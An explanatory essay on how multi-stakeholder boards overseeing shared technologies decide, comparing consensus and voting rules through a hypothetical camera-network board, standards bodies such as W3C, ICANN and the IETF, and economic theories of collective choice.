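# Consensus and Voting on Boards That Oversee Shared Technologies

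## How these boards are made up and how they decide

A multi-stakeholder board is a governing body that divides its seats among kinds of interested parties, such as companies, governments, experts and the people who use a technology or live with its effects. The seats held by one kind of party form a group, and members drawn from the users or the affected public are called community members. Such boards, and looser bodies built on the same idea, write the standards behind web pages and set policy for internet domain names. Some decide by consensus, which roughly means that they adopt a proposal only when nobody maintains a serious objection to it. Others vote, and many try for consensus first and vote if that fails. The choice of method can determine who gets their way, and anyone designing a board to oversee artificial intelligence now has to make that choice.

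Members of a multi-stakeholder board answer to different people and often want different things. By contrast, shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who all owe loyalty to the same firm. When directors disagree, they disagree about what is good for that firm, and a majority vote usually settles the matter. In a body of states, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), only governments have seats. Each government speaks for everybody in its territory, so a company or a community that wants something has to persuade its own government first.

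### Why shared technologies come under a board

Most technologies have an owner who makes the decisions, but that arrangement is harder for a standard that lets one company's phone connect to another company's headset. In *Governing the Anti-commons* (2013), the economist Timothy Simcoe tries to explain why, starting from the fact that such a technology usually becomes more useful to each user as more people join. Unlike a pasture, which suffers when too many farmers graze it, a shared technology suffers when too many people are shut out.

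People can be shut out of a technology without anybody intending it. If ten companies each hold a patent that a product needs, each sets the fee that suits it best and ignores the customers the other nine lose as a result. The combined fees are so high that fewer people use the technology than even the companies would like. Economists call this an anticommons. One way to avoid it is for the patent holders to join a single organisation that sets the terms of access. Companies that make certified Bluetooth products, for instance, must license their relevant patents to one another free of charge.

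Without a standards organisation, rival designs can compete in the market to become the common standard, a dominant firm can impose its own, or someone can build converters between incompatible systems. A standards organisation's standards usually work by endorsement, so it has to persuade companies that it cannot command. Simcoe attributes much of the credibility of formal standards bodies to their open, consensus-based process. A company that dislikes the result can leave or build something else, and this threat of exit is present in nearly every decision such a body makes.

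Simcoe's argument explains why companies sit on boards with their rivals, but it gives less reason to include the public. A better source for that is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the organisations that write US national standards. ANSI (2025) opens participation to anyone with a "direct and material interest" and asks developers to consider at least three categories of member: producers, users and general interest. Developers can add others, such as labour or the directly affected public. Under ANSI's traditional test of balance, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other.

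### One board, several rules

A hypothetical board shows how much the decision rule matters. It oversees a network of number-plate cameras used by toll companies, car parks and the police. It has 12 seats: 7 for community members, 3 for companies and 2 for government. The network currently has no limit on how long it keeps records. All 7 community members want every record deleted after 30 days, and the other 5 members oppose this.

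This board would fail ANSI's balance test because one category holds 7 of its 12 seats. However, some boards do have a community majority, such as New Zealand's Te Urewera Board, which looks after land rather than a technology.

A decision rule fixes how much agreement, and whose, a proposal needs. The same 7 supporters get very different results depending on which rule the board uses:

| Decision rule | What adoption takes | On this board | The 30-day limit |
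|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | 7 votes | Passes, 7 to 5 |
| Supermajority, here two thirds | A set share above one half | 8 votes | Fails by one vote |
| Group majorities | A majority inside each group separately | 4 community, 2 company and 2 government votes | Fails in two groups |
| Weighted voting, here 3 votes per company | A majority of votes, with some members holding more than others | 10 of 18 votes | Fails, 7 to 11 |
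| Consensus | No sustained or formal objection | Nobody keeps up an objection | Fails |
| Unanimity | Every member votes in favour | 12 votes | Fails |

Consensus and unanimity give the same result here only because the five opponents are firm. If they disliked the limit but could live with it, the board could adopt it by consensus, while under unanimity a single abstention would still block it. Rough consensus is looser than either. The chair may declare a proposal adopted once the objections have been answered, even if some members still object. The engineers who write internet standards work this way.

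When a decision needs a majority in each group, members of smaller groups have more power to block it. A majority of the two government members is both of them, so either one can block a decision alone, while it takes four community members to do the same.

Boards that weight votes usually do so by money or size. The 3 votes per company in the table might reflect who pays for the cameras, and they turn a community majority into a minority. Several standards bodies do not allow such weighting. At The Open Group, a technology consortium, each company has one vote whatever its size, according to the consortium's *Guidance on Decision-Making*.

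The result also depends on whether abstentions count. Two thirds of 12 seats is 8, but many bodies leave abstentions out of the count. Suppose the two government members, who had opposed the limit, abstain, so that the vote is 7 to 3, or 70% in favour. That meets the example ANSI gives of a suitable rule, under which a majority of the body must take part and two thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. It falls short of the 75% that The Open Group asks for. If one company that had opposed the limit also abstains, the vote is 7 to 2, or 78%, and the limit passes under both rules without gaining any supporters.

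### What "consensus" officially means

The table's definition, no sustained or formal objection, fairly summarizes common usage. The official definitions differ from it and from each other enough to change results.

ANSI's definition of consensus is the closest to a vote. It requires the agreement of "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity", as well as considering every objection and trying to resolve it. Each standards developer must show that it has consensus, partly through a ballot.

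ISO and IEC, the two organisations behind most international industrial standards, define consensus in their shared directives as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from "any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026). The European Union's regulation on standards uses nearly the same words, as Nottingham (2024) notes in *Consensus in Internet Standards*. The directives leave the committee's leadership to decide, case by case, who the concerned interests are, whether the objectors are an important part of them, and whether they have maintained their objection in minuted meetings. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition but need not succeed, so the opposition is not a veto.

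The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, defines consensus more strictly. Under the definition quoted by Nottingham, who has worked on internet standards for years, a substantial number of people must support the decision and nobody may have a sustained objection. In theory one person can prevent consensus, but in practice W3C's *Process Document* (2023) lets the chair record a decision despite dissent once the group has properly considered the dissenters' concerns. The details of W3C procedure here come from the 2023 text, which a newer edition replaced in August 2025 (W3C, 2025).

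At ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, agreement comes in grades. ICANN's *GNSO Operating Procedures* (2026) cover the working groups that draft policy for generic domains such as .com, and the chair of a working group has to give each recommendation one of these labels:

- Full consensus: nobody speaks against it in the last readings.
- Consensus: most agree and only a small minority disagrees.
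- Strong support but significant opposition: most support it, but a significant number do not.
- Divergence: no position has strong support, and there are many points of view.
- Minority view: a small number of people support the proposal.

The boundaries between the labels are matters of judgement, and ICANN admits that the middle ones are hard to draw. Readers still learn more from the labels than from a yes or no. The final report shows when a recommendation went forward over heavy opposition, and it includes the minority's own text. Policy working groups must use the word "consensus" in their reports, not a near-synonym such as "rough consensus", because the choice may have legal implications.

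US law has an even stricter definition. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, a federal agency can bring the affected interests together in a committee to draft a regulation. The act, as published on the US government's govinfo site, defines consensus as "unanimous concurrence among the interests represented". The committee may agree on a looser definition, so its members may end up negotiating what counts as agreement before they negotiate the regulation. The definition is also unusual because it applies to interests rather than people. On the camera board, that would plausibly mean three interests, each with something close to a veto.

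An 11 to 1 split shows the differences between these definitions better than the 7 to 5 split, which fails nearly all of them. Suppose 11 members support the limit and one company member will not give way. This easily meets ANSI's definition. An ISO/IEC chair would probably find that one of the three company members is not an important part of the interests concerned, note the objection and carry on. ICANN would call this consensus, one step below full consensus. At W3C there would be no consensus, but the chair could record the decision with dissent. Under the statute's basic definition, the result would depend on whether the lone objector speaks for the companies as a whole.

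Under W3C's definition, people who say nothing are abstaining, which doesn't prevent consensus as long as a substantial number of others are in favour. The 2023 text advises groups to set a minimum level of active support, to avoid decisions that hardly anyone cares about. The Open Group warns chairs not to interpret silence as agreement or let others do so.

### From proposal to decision

Most boards apply these definitions through much the same procedure. Someone makes a proposal, the members discuss it, the chair asks for objections, and the proposer amends it. This repeats until the chair finds consensus or gives up.

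Getting a proposal onto the agenda can be difficult. ISO/IEC committees take up a new standard only if two thirds of the full members voting approve it and at least four or five of those in favour, depending on the committee's size, promise to provide experts for the work. A no vote counts only if the member gives a reason. Under a similar two-thirds rule, the camera board's 7 community members could not open the subject unless two opponents abstained or one agreed that it was worth discussing.

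Suppose the board does take it up. The companies explain that drivers dispute toll charges for up to three months, and that a company cannot answer those disputes if it has deleted the record. The government members are worried about police investigations already under way. At ISO/IEC, a draft would now go out for comment, normally for eight weeks, and the committee would have to respond to every comment.

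To test for consensus, the chair then asks whether anyone objects and, more usefully, what change would resolve the objection. At W3C, a Formal Objection, the written kind that triggers an official response, should cite technical arguments and propose changes that would remove it. W3C also prefers the proposal with the weakest objections over one that has a large majority but draws strong objections from a few people. ICANN chairs publish an estimate of the level of support, hear the group's response, and publish revised estimates until the group accepts one. They may run a poll in rare cases, but ICANN warns them not to let polls turn into votes, partly because people end up arguing about what the question meant.

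The community members amend the limit so that the network will delete records after 30 days, except those that a court has ordered it to keep. The government members drop their objection, and the count is now 9 to 3. That is enough for two thirds, and exactly enough for three quarters. It still fails by group majorities, because no company supports it. Whether it counts as consensus depends on the chair. The three companies are only a quarter of the board, but they are the whole of one concerned interest and would have to do the deleting. An ISO/IEC chair could reasonably call that sustained opposition, try again to resolve it, and finally proceed despite it, but a chair who took the table's plain definition literally would have to stop.

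If the companies will not move, the board may have a fallback vote, which it can hold only after an attempt at consensus has failed. W3C allows one when the chair determines that discussion and compromise are exhausted and only a vote can break the deadlock. The chair has to record the issue, the decision to vote, the outcome and any Formal Objections, and each organisation gets at most one vote however many people it sends. CNTT's *Concensus-based Decision Making* sets out a simpler fallback for a telecoms industry group, in which more than 50% of the valid votes decides. But it also restricts who can vote. For example, a member organisation has to have attended at least five meetings in the previous three months and contributed a certain amount of work. Conditions like these reward the people who do the job, but they also favour members whose employers pay them to attend. If two community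 members on the camera board lost their votes this way, the original 7 to 5 would become 5 to 5, and the limit would fail.

Losing members can often appeal. At W3C, a Formal Objection goes first to the staff, who investigate and try to mediate. If that fails, within 90 days they must start forming a council from two standing bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. The council should also decide by consensus, but if it cannot, its chair may call a vote. A simple majority wins, and the chair breaks a tie. One of the best-known consensus bodies can therefore settle its hardest disputes by majority vote, though the voters are not the group that had the original disagreement.

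### What happens if the board does nothing

Many boards have no fallback vote, or have one with a threshold that neither side can reach. If members of such a board cannot agree, the meeting ends without a decision and the default applies, which is whatever happens if the board adopts nothing. On the camera board, the default lets the network keep its records with no time limit. The 5 opponents wanted that outcome, so they can win by refusing to agree under every rule in the table except simple majority. Under weighted voting, they hold a majority of the weighted votes and can win the vote itself.

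If the network's permission to run instead expires each December, the cameras go off unless the board renews it. The company and government members, who have 5 votes, propose a renewal with no limit on records. Under a two-thirds rule they need 8 votes, so they must win over three community members. Under group majorities, the proposal fails in the community group. Under consensus, one sustained community objection is enough to block it. Changing the default moves the power to block from the 5 company and government members to the 7 community members, even though the seats, the voting rule and everyone's opinions stay the same.

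The community members can block a renewal, but they cannot pass one on their own terms, because a renewal with the 30-day limit also needs 8 votes and has only 7. However, if the companies now reject the limited renewal, the cameras go off, and the companies would probably rather run the network with a limit than not at all. The community members should therefore get their limit, provided that they really would accept having no cameras. If they depend on the network too, perhaps because it keeps lorries out of their streets, the companies may guess that they will give in when December comes, and hold out.

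A default only matters to people who can block a decision but cannot make one, so the new default makes less difference under the two rules that let one side win a vote alone. With a simple majority, the 7 could already pass the limit. With weighted voting, the other 5 members hold 11 of the 18 votes and can renew the network without any community votes.

Real bodies use expiring defaults too. Approval of an American National Standard ordinarily lapses after ten years if nobody has reaffirmed it. In a more consequential recent case, WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as films and software, but had to keep renewing the agreement by consensus. The renewal failed at a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026. The United States had wanted five more years, while Brazil and others wanted two at most or none, according to Outlook Business'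 *Streaming Netflix, Downloading Games May Get Costlier as WTO's 27-Year Digital Tariff*.

Diplomatic sources told the news agency AFP that Brazil blocked the text at the last minute over an unrelated issue, the lack of progress in talks on agriculture (Hürriyet Daily News, *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*, 2026). The promise expired the same day, which left members free to impose duties, though none followed automatically. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a later two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended with the promise still lapsed. When something valuable expires unless everyone agrees to keep it, any member can block its renewal to press an unrelated demand. The camera board's companies could face this every December.

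A board can also use reversed consensus, under which a measure takes effect unless everyone agrees to stop it. The WTO has used this rule in trade disputes. If the camera board applied it to the 30-day limit, the limit would take effect unless all 12 members agreed to drop it, so a single community member could prevent it from being dropped.

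## The case for deciding by consensus

On the camera board, three company members can hold up a limit on records that the other nine accept. Supporters of consensus know this can happen, but they make four main arguments for it. Consensus stops a board from imposing losses on members who never agreed to them. It makes the board deal with the reasons behind an objection, which a vote count leaves out. It suits bodies that cannot compel anyone and so depend on their members to carry out decisions. And it attracts parties that would not join a body that could overrule them on what matters most to them.

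### No losses without consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the argument about losses its best-known form in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They start from the idea of an external cost, a loss that falls on somebody who can neither prevent it nor claim compensation. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry, and the usual remedy is for the community to act together. But in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they point out that a majority vote also imposes external costs on the people who lose it. A member can be sure of avoiding these costs only if nothing passes without that member's agreement.

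Unanimity also spares members from judging whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. If all the members freely agree to a change, it presumably leaves some better off and none worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. A change that passes by 7 votes to 5 may leave the five worse off, and they may lose far more than the seven gain.

A proposal can win everyone's agreement without benefiting everyone directly, because the people who gain can pay the people who lose. Buchanan and Tullock suggest taxing the homeowners near the factory and using the money to help its owners buy equipment that cuts the smoke. If the smoke does more damage to the homeowners than the equipment costs, some version of this deal benefits both sides. On the camera board, the community members could offer to help pay for a separate archive of disputed toll charges.

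However, unanimity guards only against losses that a decision causes. It makes it harder for drivers to end a loss they never agreed to, such as having the network store their movements for ever. Compensation does not solve this, because the starting point determines who has to pay. The neighbours have to pay the factory to stop smoking if it may smoke until everyone agrees otherwise, whereas the factory has to pay them if it needs their permission to start. Buchanan and Tullock take the initial rights as given, so their argument is strongest when everyone can live with the default.

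### Balancing two costs

Buchanan and Tullock do not recommend unanimity for everything, because reaching agreement also has costs. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* imagines a person choosing a decision rule before knowing which proposals will come up or which side of them they will be on. As the number of people who must agree rises, the expected cost of being outvoted falls, reaching zero at unanimity, while the cost of reaching agreement rises, steeply so near unanimity. If a proposal needs 7 votes out of 12, a member who asks too much for a yes can be replaced by another, but if it needs all 12, no one can be replaced and the most stubborn member can hold out for most of the gains. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

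The chapter has curves but no numbers, so the numbers in this example of the 12-seat camera board are invented. Suppose each proposal passes with exactly the votes it needs and every member is equally likely to be outvoted. If 7 votes are enough, 5 members are outvoted, so each member's chance of being outvoted is 5 in 12. If being outvoted means a loss of 24 units, each member's expected loss is 10 units. Reaching agreement among 7 members takes another 4 units from each of them, for a total of 14.

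| Votes needed | Chance of losing | Cost of reaching agreement | Total if a loss costs 24 | Total if a loss costs 120 | Total if a loss costs 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 in 12 | 4 | 14 | 54 | 154 |
| 8 | 4 in 12 | 5 | **13** | 45 | 125 |
| 9 | 3 in 12 | 8 | 14 | 38 | 98 |
| 10 | 2 in 12 | 12 | 16 | 32 | 72 |
| 11 | 1 in 12 | 18 | 20 | **28** | 48 |
| 12 | None | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

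For minor matters, the best rule is 8 of 12 votes, or two thirds. The best rule rises to 11 votes when the harm from losing is 120, and to unanimity when it is 360. Requiring 12 votes instead of 11 adds 22 to the burden of reaching agreement and removes a 1 in 12 chance of losing, so unanimity is better once the harm from losing exceeds 264.

Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity when a decision could take away their property or other established rights. For example, a planning board that wants to change the permitted use of one piece of land may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. Buchanan and Tullock see a simple majority as only one of many possible thresholds, suited to cases where being outvoted burdens people less than bargaining would.

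The push towards unanimity depends on the table's assumption that the cost of agreement is the same whatever the stakes. In practice, people probably bargain harder when they have more to lose, and a holdout can demand more. If the cost of agreement rose fivefold along with the loss, from 24 to 120, every total in the first column of totals would be five times larger, and the best rule would still be 8 votes. High stakes favour unanimity only if the cost of being outvoted grows faster than the cost of agreement.

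A more serious problem for multi-stakeholder boards is that members often know in advance which side they will be on. If a company expects the nine non-company members to oppose it every time, it expects to lose under any rule that requires nine votes or fewer. Under a 10-vote rule, the nine must win over one of the three companies, so each company has a 2 in 3 chance of losing. If a loss costs 120, the company's total cost is 92 under a 10-vote rule, 58 under an 11-vote rule and 40 under unanimity, so it prefers unanimity. A community member who expects to win every time bears only the cost of reaching agreement. That member prefers a simple majority, where the cost is 4, so no single rule suits both.

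Buchanan and Tullock accept this limit, writing that their analysis has little relevance where a society is sharply split into groups that form predictable coalitions and one of them already has a clear advantage. They add that coalitions tend to be short-lived when people can move between groups. The camera board partly fits this pattern, since the government members sided with the companies until the community members changed the proposal. But companies rarely become community members, so a board made up of groups is a harder case than the one they model.

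### What an objection tells a board

A vote count records how many people oppose a proposal but not why. Randall Peterson, a professor at London Business School, describes a large British company whose directors recruited a financial expert to the board and then repeatedly outvoted her. When she asked the chair why, he suggested that the other directors thought a newcomer could not understand the company. In *It's Time to Vote Majority Rule Off the Company Board* (2018), Peterson proposes replacing majority rule with "qualified consensus", in which a proposal passes if a majority favours it and nobody believes it is fundamentally wrong, as opposed to merely second best. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the distinction between wrong and second best is useful, and engineers have built a procedure on a similar one.

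Those engineers work in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no formal members, and anyone can take part, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Its participants often quote a 1992 talk by Dave Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, gives the fullest account of what rough consensus means.

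Resnick advises the chair of a working group to ask whether anyone cannot live with a design, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, because somebody always prefers another. The group can then change the design to remove the problem, or explain why it is leaving the design alone. Suppose an objector says that protocol Y is more elegant than protocol X. The others may agree, but answer that they have plenty of working code similar to X and that an untested design is riskier. If the chair finds that the group has honestly considered the point, there is rough consensus. A large majority that merely repeats that the objection is invalid has not answered it.

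At face-to-face meetings the chair sometimes asks people to hum for or against an option instead of raising their hands. Humming is meant to make it hard to count heads, and it also shows strength of feeling. A few loud hums for option A and many half-hearted ones for option B may mean that some people see serious problems with B, so the chair might start by discussing A. In *Introducing the Meetecho Virtual Hum tool*, a later mailing-list discussion of a humming tool for online meetings, Resnick agreed with a colleague that it was useful for strong opinions to carry more weight than weak ones. But some people naturally hum louder than others, and a chair who asks about one option first can change the answer, so Resnick wants hums to start discussions and never to settle them. When the hums are evenly split, it does not matter where the discussion starts, and some groups have flipped a coin.

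He argues that five people with a sound objection can outweigh a hundred supporters. He imagines a working group in which a hundred people say that a protocol is ready to publish, and a handful reply that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down when traffic is heavy. If nobody answers the objection, the group does not have consensus, however many people support the protocol.

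Resnick also describes the opposite case, in which the majority loses. About half a dozen experts discuss a design and reject one member's favourite algorithm, giving their reasons. That member then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages demanding it. The chair asks each of them for new information, and none replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the original design, with five people in favour and a hundred against. If a body that anyone can join simply counted votes, a company could win by sending employees who had no part in the work.

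Not everyone in the IETF agreed that this described their practice. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) complained that Resnick was in effect offering "fundamental enhancements" to it. The IETF's guidelines said that the "dominant view" should generally prevail, that 51% of a group was not rough consensus, and that 99% was better than rough. Resnick acknowledged in the published version that his account differed from the guidelines. The debate has since moved toward his view, and in slides that the IETF (2025) used to present a revision of the guidelines, a reference to his document replaces the percentages.

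A recent dispute shows how hard it is for a group that decides by consensus to avoid counting supporters. The IETF group responsible for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, was deciding whether to publish a way of using ML-KEM on its own. ML-KEM is a method for agreeing encryption keys that should withstand quantum computers, and critics wanted it used only alongside an older method in case it had a flaw. The chairs found no consensus after a first call for views, but in July 2026, after a third, they declared rough consensus, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*. One of the chairs wrote that raw counts could not establish rough consensus, but the chairs also put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise.

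Objections improved the text. One critic wrote that a new draft had resolved his technical objections. Another pointed out that the method revealed raw output from one side's random-number generator to the other, and the authors added text about it. However, the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote in July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer, but faults the chairs for reporting a fraction without explaining how they chose whom to count. In the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, one angry participant wrote that the IETF votes, whatever it calls the process, and that both sides had tried to stack the vote.

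The draft *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) proposes rules that would make such a call harder to defend. Nobody's reputation or history with the group would count, which would seem to rule out a tally of established participants. A chair who overrides an objection after full discussion would have to give reasons, and name the alternatives if the objection identified a real problem. Much would still depend on the chair's judgement.

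The information argument has a weakness that better rules for chairs cannot fix, which is that a board can collect and answer objections without giving anyone the power to block. It could require a written reply to every objection and then vote, and ISO/IEC committees already do something close to this when they answer comments on a draft. Resnick replies that people listen less when they know they can win a vote. In his experience, groups that settle hard questions by majority become more polarised. That is plausible, but it is one engineer's experience, and the IETF's working groups are unusual in that participants can often test who is right by building what they propose.

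### When silence looks like agreement

Critics often say that boards deciding by consensus mistake silence for agreement. A member who is tired, junior or outnumbered stops talking, the chair hears no objection, and the minutes record a consensus that never existed. Peterson, who favours consensus, describes a worse version, known as groupthink, in which every director has doubts but nobody speaks because each believes they are the only one.

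Resnick agrees that this kind of consensus is worthless. If a member still thinks a design is deeply flawed but says "Forget it, do what you want", that member has given up, and the flaw is still there. Likewise, two members who each drop their objection to the other's proposal leave the group with two flaws. The chair should make sure the group answers the technical point even if the person who raised it has left. Resnick also tells chairs who already sense consensus to ask for concerns instead of taking a poll, because a poll can discourage a minority from speaking.

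Nottingham and Resnick are a little less strict in their 2026 draft. They let silence count as assent if nobody has contested the proposal and people had enough notice and time to respond. If views have conflicted, the chair has to ask those who disagreed whether they can live with the outcome. But the draft treats an objection as dealt with if the objector "declines to press it further", even if the proposal has not changed. That is hard to tell apart from objectors giving up, which Resnick warned about in 2014.

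These replies work for objections that someone has raised, but they do little for the unvoiced doubts that worry Peterson. He recommends building enough trust for directors to admit their doubts. A board could also ask every member to write down their concerns before the discussion starts, so that everyone gives a view, as in a ballot, without a vote being taken.

### Rules that people have to adopt

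One argument for consensus is that people who are outvoted can refuse to adopt the result. The IETF (2024) describes the internet as a collection of independent networks that communicate through "voluntary adherence" to open protocols, so the makers of routers and browsers can leave out a protocol they dislike, in which case outvoting them achieves nothing. The software consultant Karsten Wade makes the same point about open-source software in All Things Open's *Consensus and the Open Source AI Definition*. Contributors can leave whenever they like, so he thinks a few dozen dissenters may be a sign of serious trouble.

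On this view, an objection matters partly because it helps predict whether anyone will use the standard. Nottingham and Resnick would let a chair give weight to whether companies intend to implement a proposal, and more weight to whether they already have. They treat this as evidence about adoption and give companies no extra standing in the decision.

The ML-KEM dispute, though, suggests that adoption can happen without consensus. Some software already used ML-KEM on its own while the IETF was still arguing about it, and other standards bodies had written in support of publishing the specification. A proposal needs the cooperation of its implementers, who may be only a few of the participants.

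On a board that includes the public, the adoption argument favors the members who have to carry out decisions. The companies and the government run the cameras and would have to delete the records, while the seven community members have nothing to implement. Taken alone, the argument would give the companies a veto and the community members no protection. Drivers can complain to the press or avoid certain car parks, but they cannot easily opt out of cameras that the police use. The argument is also much weaker when a law makes a board's decisions binding, although members who lose a vote may still comply slowly or badly.

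Even committed supporters of consensus feel pressure to move on. In 2024, when the Open Source Initiative was about to publish its definition of open-source AI over the objections of several well-known people, Wade wrote that in rough consensus even one hard objection "demands resolution". But he recommended publishing the definition and dealing with the objections afterwards, which would have given the objectors very little reason to expect a change.

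### Getting people to join

Buchanan and Tullock's model also explains why parties refuse to join some bodies. A person compares the cost of belonging under a given rule with the cost of having no collective decision. In the table's column where a loss costs 120, suppose that managing without a board costs each member 35, perhaps because their systems don't work together. Joining is then worthwhile only if the board requires 10 or 11 votes, which cost 32 and 28 respectively. With fewer votes, the risk of being outvoted is too high, and with unanimity, bargaining takes too much effort.

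Members may also trust a body with more authority if it cannot easily overrule them. Buchanan and Tullock cite the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who suggested that a legislature requiring near-unanimity might quickly approve some public spending that could not win even a majority if the government financed it in the usual way.

How much protection a party can demand depends on how badly it needs the board. If a government's threat to impose its own rules raises the cost of staying out from 35 to 60, every rule in that column becomes better than staying out, including a simple majority. A company that says it will never accept majority voting may only mean that it can comfortably stay out. Critics can also argue that a body designed to attract everyone may attract parties who join in order to block it. BCAAFC's *Summary of Key Learnings* (2026), guidance for nonprofit boards in British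 Columbia, warns about directors who use consensus as a personal veto.

The usual reply is to protect people only on the matters most important to them. Buchanan and Tullock think it rational to use stricter decision rules for decisions that could seriously harm a member. They also expect people to accept a lower threshold if the body can only make general rules, because a majority then cannot single out a minority for special burdens. The BCAAFC guidance suggests consensus for large strategic questions and a vote on urgent questions where delay could do harm.

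The camera board could follow this advice by requiring the companies' consent to any new charge on them and deciding everything else by majority. Drawing up the list of subjects that require consent would be difficult. The companies would probably want it to include the deletion of records, and the community members would then have to decide whether such a board was worth joining.

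## The case for deciding by vote

Buchanan and Tullock count the harm that a decision does to people who never agreed to it. Supporters of voting also count the harm to people who wanted a decision and did not get one. If the camera board never agrees on a limit, its seven community members lose something too. A board that gives both harms equal weight has good reason to let the larger side win.

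### What only majority rule can do

The mathematician Kenneth May gave majority rule its best-known formal defence in 1952. He considered a choice between two options, such as a limit on records and no limit, where each member votes for one option, votes for the other or abstains. He then set four conditions for the decision rule:

- It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes.
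- It treats members alike. If two members swap votes, the result stays the same.
- It treats options alike. If every member switches sides, the result switches too.
- It responds to each vote. If an option is tied or ahead and one member moves towards it, that option wins.

May proved that a simple majority of the people who vote yes or no is the only rule that meets all four conditions. If members count equally, only the totals matter. Suppose the limit and no limit get 5 votes each, with 2 abstentions. If everybody switched sides, the totals would stay the same, so the result would have to stay the same too. But the third condition requires the result to switch, so it must be a tie. One extra vote for the limit must then break the tie in its favor, and further votes keep it ahead.

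Every other rule on the camera board therefore breaks at least one condition. Weighted voting treats members differently. A two-thirds rule, consensus and unanimity treat the options differently, since 7 votes for the limit do not pass it but 5 votes against are enough to stop it. Group majorities treat both members and options differently.

Making change harder than keeping an existing arrangement is a fault if the two options deserve equal treatment. But a board may reasonably ask more of those who want change if people have built their lives around the arrangement, or if a mistake would be hard to undo.

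The theorem also covers only two options. Suppose the board has money for only one of warning signs, security audits or lower fees. Four members rank them in that order, four prefer audits, then lower fees, then signs, and four prefer lower fees, then signs, then audits. Signs beat audits, audits beat lower fees, and lower fees beat signs, each by 8 to 4. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes chooses the result.

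### Getting your way most often

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which rule would make a board's decisions match one member's wishes most often. Like Buchanan and Tullock's imaginary founder, this member does not know which proposals will come up. Unlike the founder, the member minds just as much when a proposal they support fails as when one they oppose passes. Michael Taylor proved that year that simple majority is the best rule for this member.

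In a 7 to 5 vote for the limit, adopting it satisfies seven members and rejecting it satisfies five, so a member picked at random is more likely to be satisfied if the larger side wins. The same holds for any uneven split. If each of the 12 members is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, a simple majority gives a member the result they want about 61% of the time. The figure is 58% under a two-thirds rule and 50% under unanimity, where members who oppose a proposal always get their way and members who support one almost never do.

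The result assumes that supporters are as disappointed when a proposal fails as opponents are when it passes. If each opponent loses twice as much from a proposal as each supporter gains, the gains and losses balance when supporters outnumber opponents by two to one, so the right threshold is two thirds. On a board of 12, unanimity is best only if an opponent loses more than 11 times what a supporter gains. That may be true of a decision that takes away somebody's home, but it is a strong assumption for most decisions.

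Like Buchanan and Tullock's model, the result does not apply to members who know in advance which side they will be on. A rule that most often satisfies most members can still disappoint the same few members in every vote.

### Getting the right answer

Some questions that come before a board have a right answer, even if members want different things. One example is whether a 30-day limit would stop companies from answering toll disputes. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a majority may do well on such questions. If nine members are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five are right is about 73%, so the majority is more reliable than any single member. With 99 such members, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The chance that all nine members of the smaller board are right is about 1%.

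That comparison makes majority rule look better than it is because it leaves out bad proposals, and a board that needs nine yes votes adopts hardly any of them. The table shows both errors, rejecting good proposals and adopting bad ones, assuming that members judge good and bad proposals equally well. The last column also assumes that half of all proposals are good.

| Yes votes needed out of 9 | Chance of adopting a good proposal | Chance of adopting a bad one | Best rule if adopting a bad proposal costs this many times as much as missing a good one |
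|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| 6 | 48% | 10% | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| 7 | 23% | 2.5% | 3.4 to 7.6 |
| 8 | 7% | 0.4% | 7.6 to 17 |
| 9 | 1% | 0.03% | More than 17 |

Unanimity makes sense here only if a bad adoption is at least 17 times worse than a missed opportunity. That may be true of some decisions about dangerous technology, but if a bad adoption is only 3 or 5 times worse, a supermajority is enough.

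Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority can also be less reliable than a single member. If each member of a nine-person board is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. The theorem also assumes that members vote for what they believe, which people do not always do, especially when a decision must be unanimous.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail on a real board. Members read the same briefing, defer to the same expert or work for the same employer. If three of the nine always copy one adviser, the majority's accuracy falls from 73% to 67%. If five do, the adviser decides every vote and accuracy falls to 60%. If discussion raises each member's accuracy from 60% to 70% and leaves their mistakes unrelated, the majority is right 90% of the time. If it raises accuracy by the same amount but leads all nine to the same opinion, the board is right 70%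 of the time, slightly less than the 73% it would reach by voting without discussion.

### Who gains when nothing passes

The most common complaint about consensus is that it favours whoever prefers the default. On the camera board, members who oppose a limit don't have to persuade anyone, and can ask for something in return for giving way.

This advantage often grows over time. Each month without a limit adds more records, and the companies build more of their business around them, so a limit becomes harder to introduce. The companies therefore benefit from delay even if the limit eventually passes.

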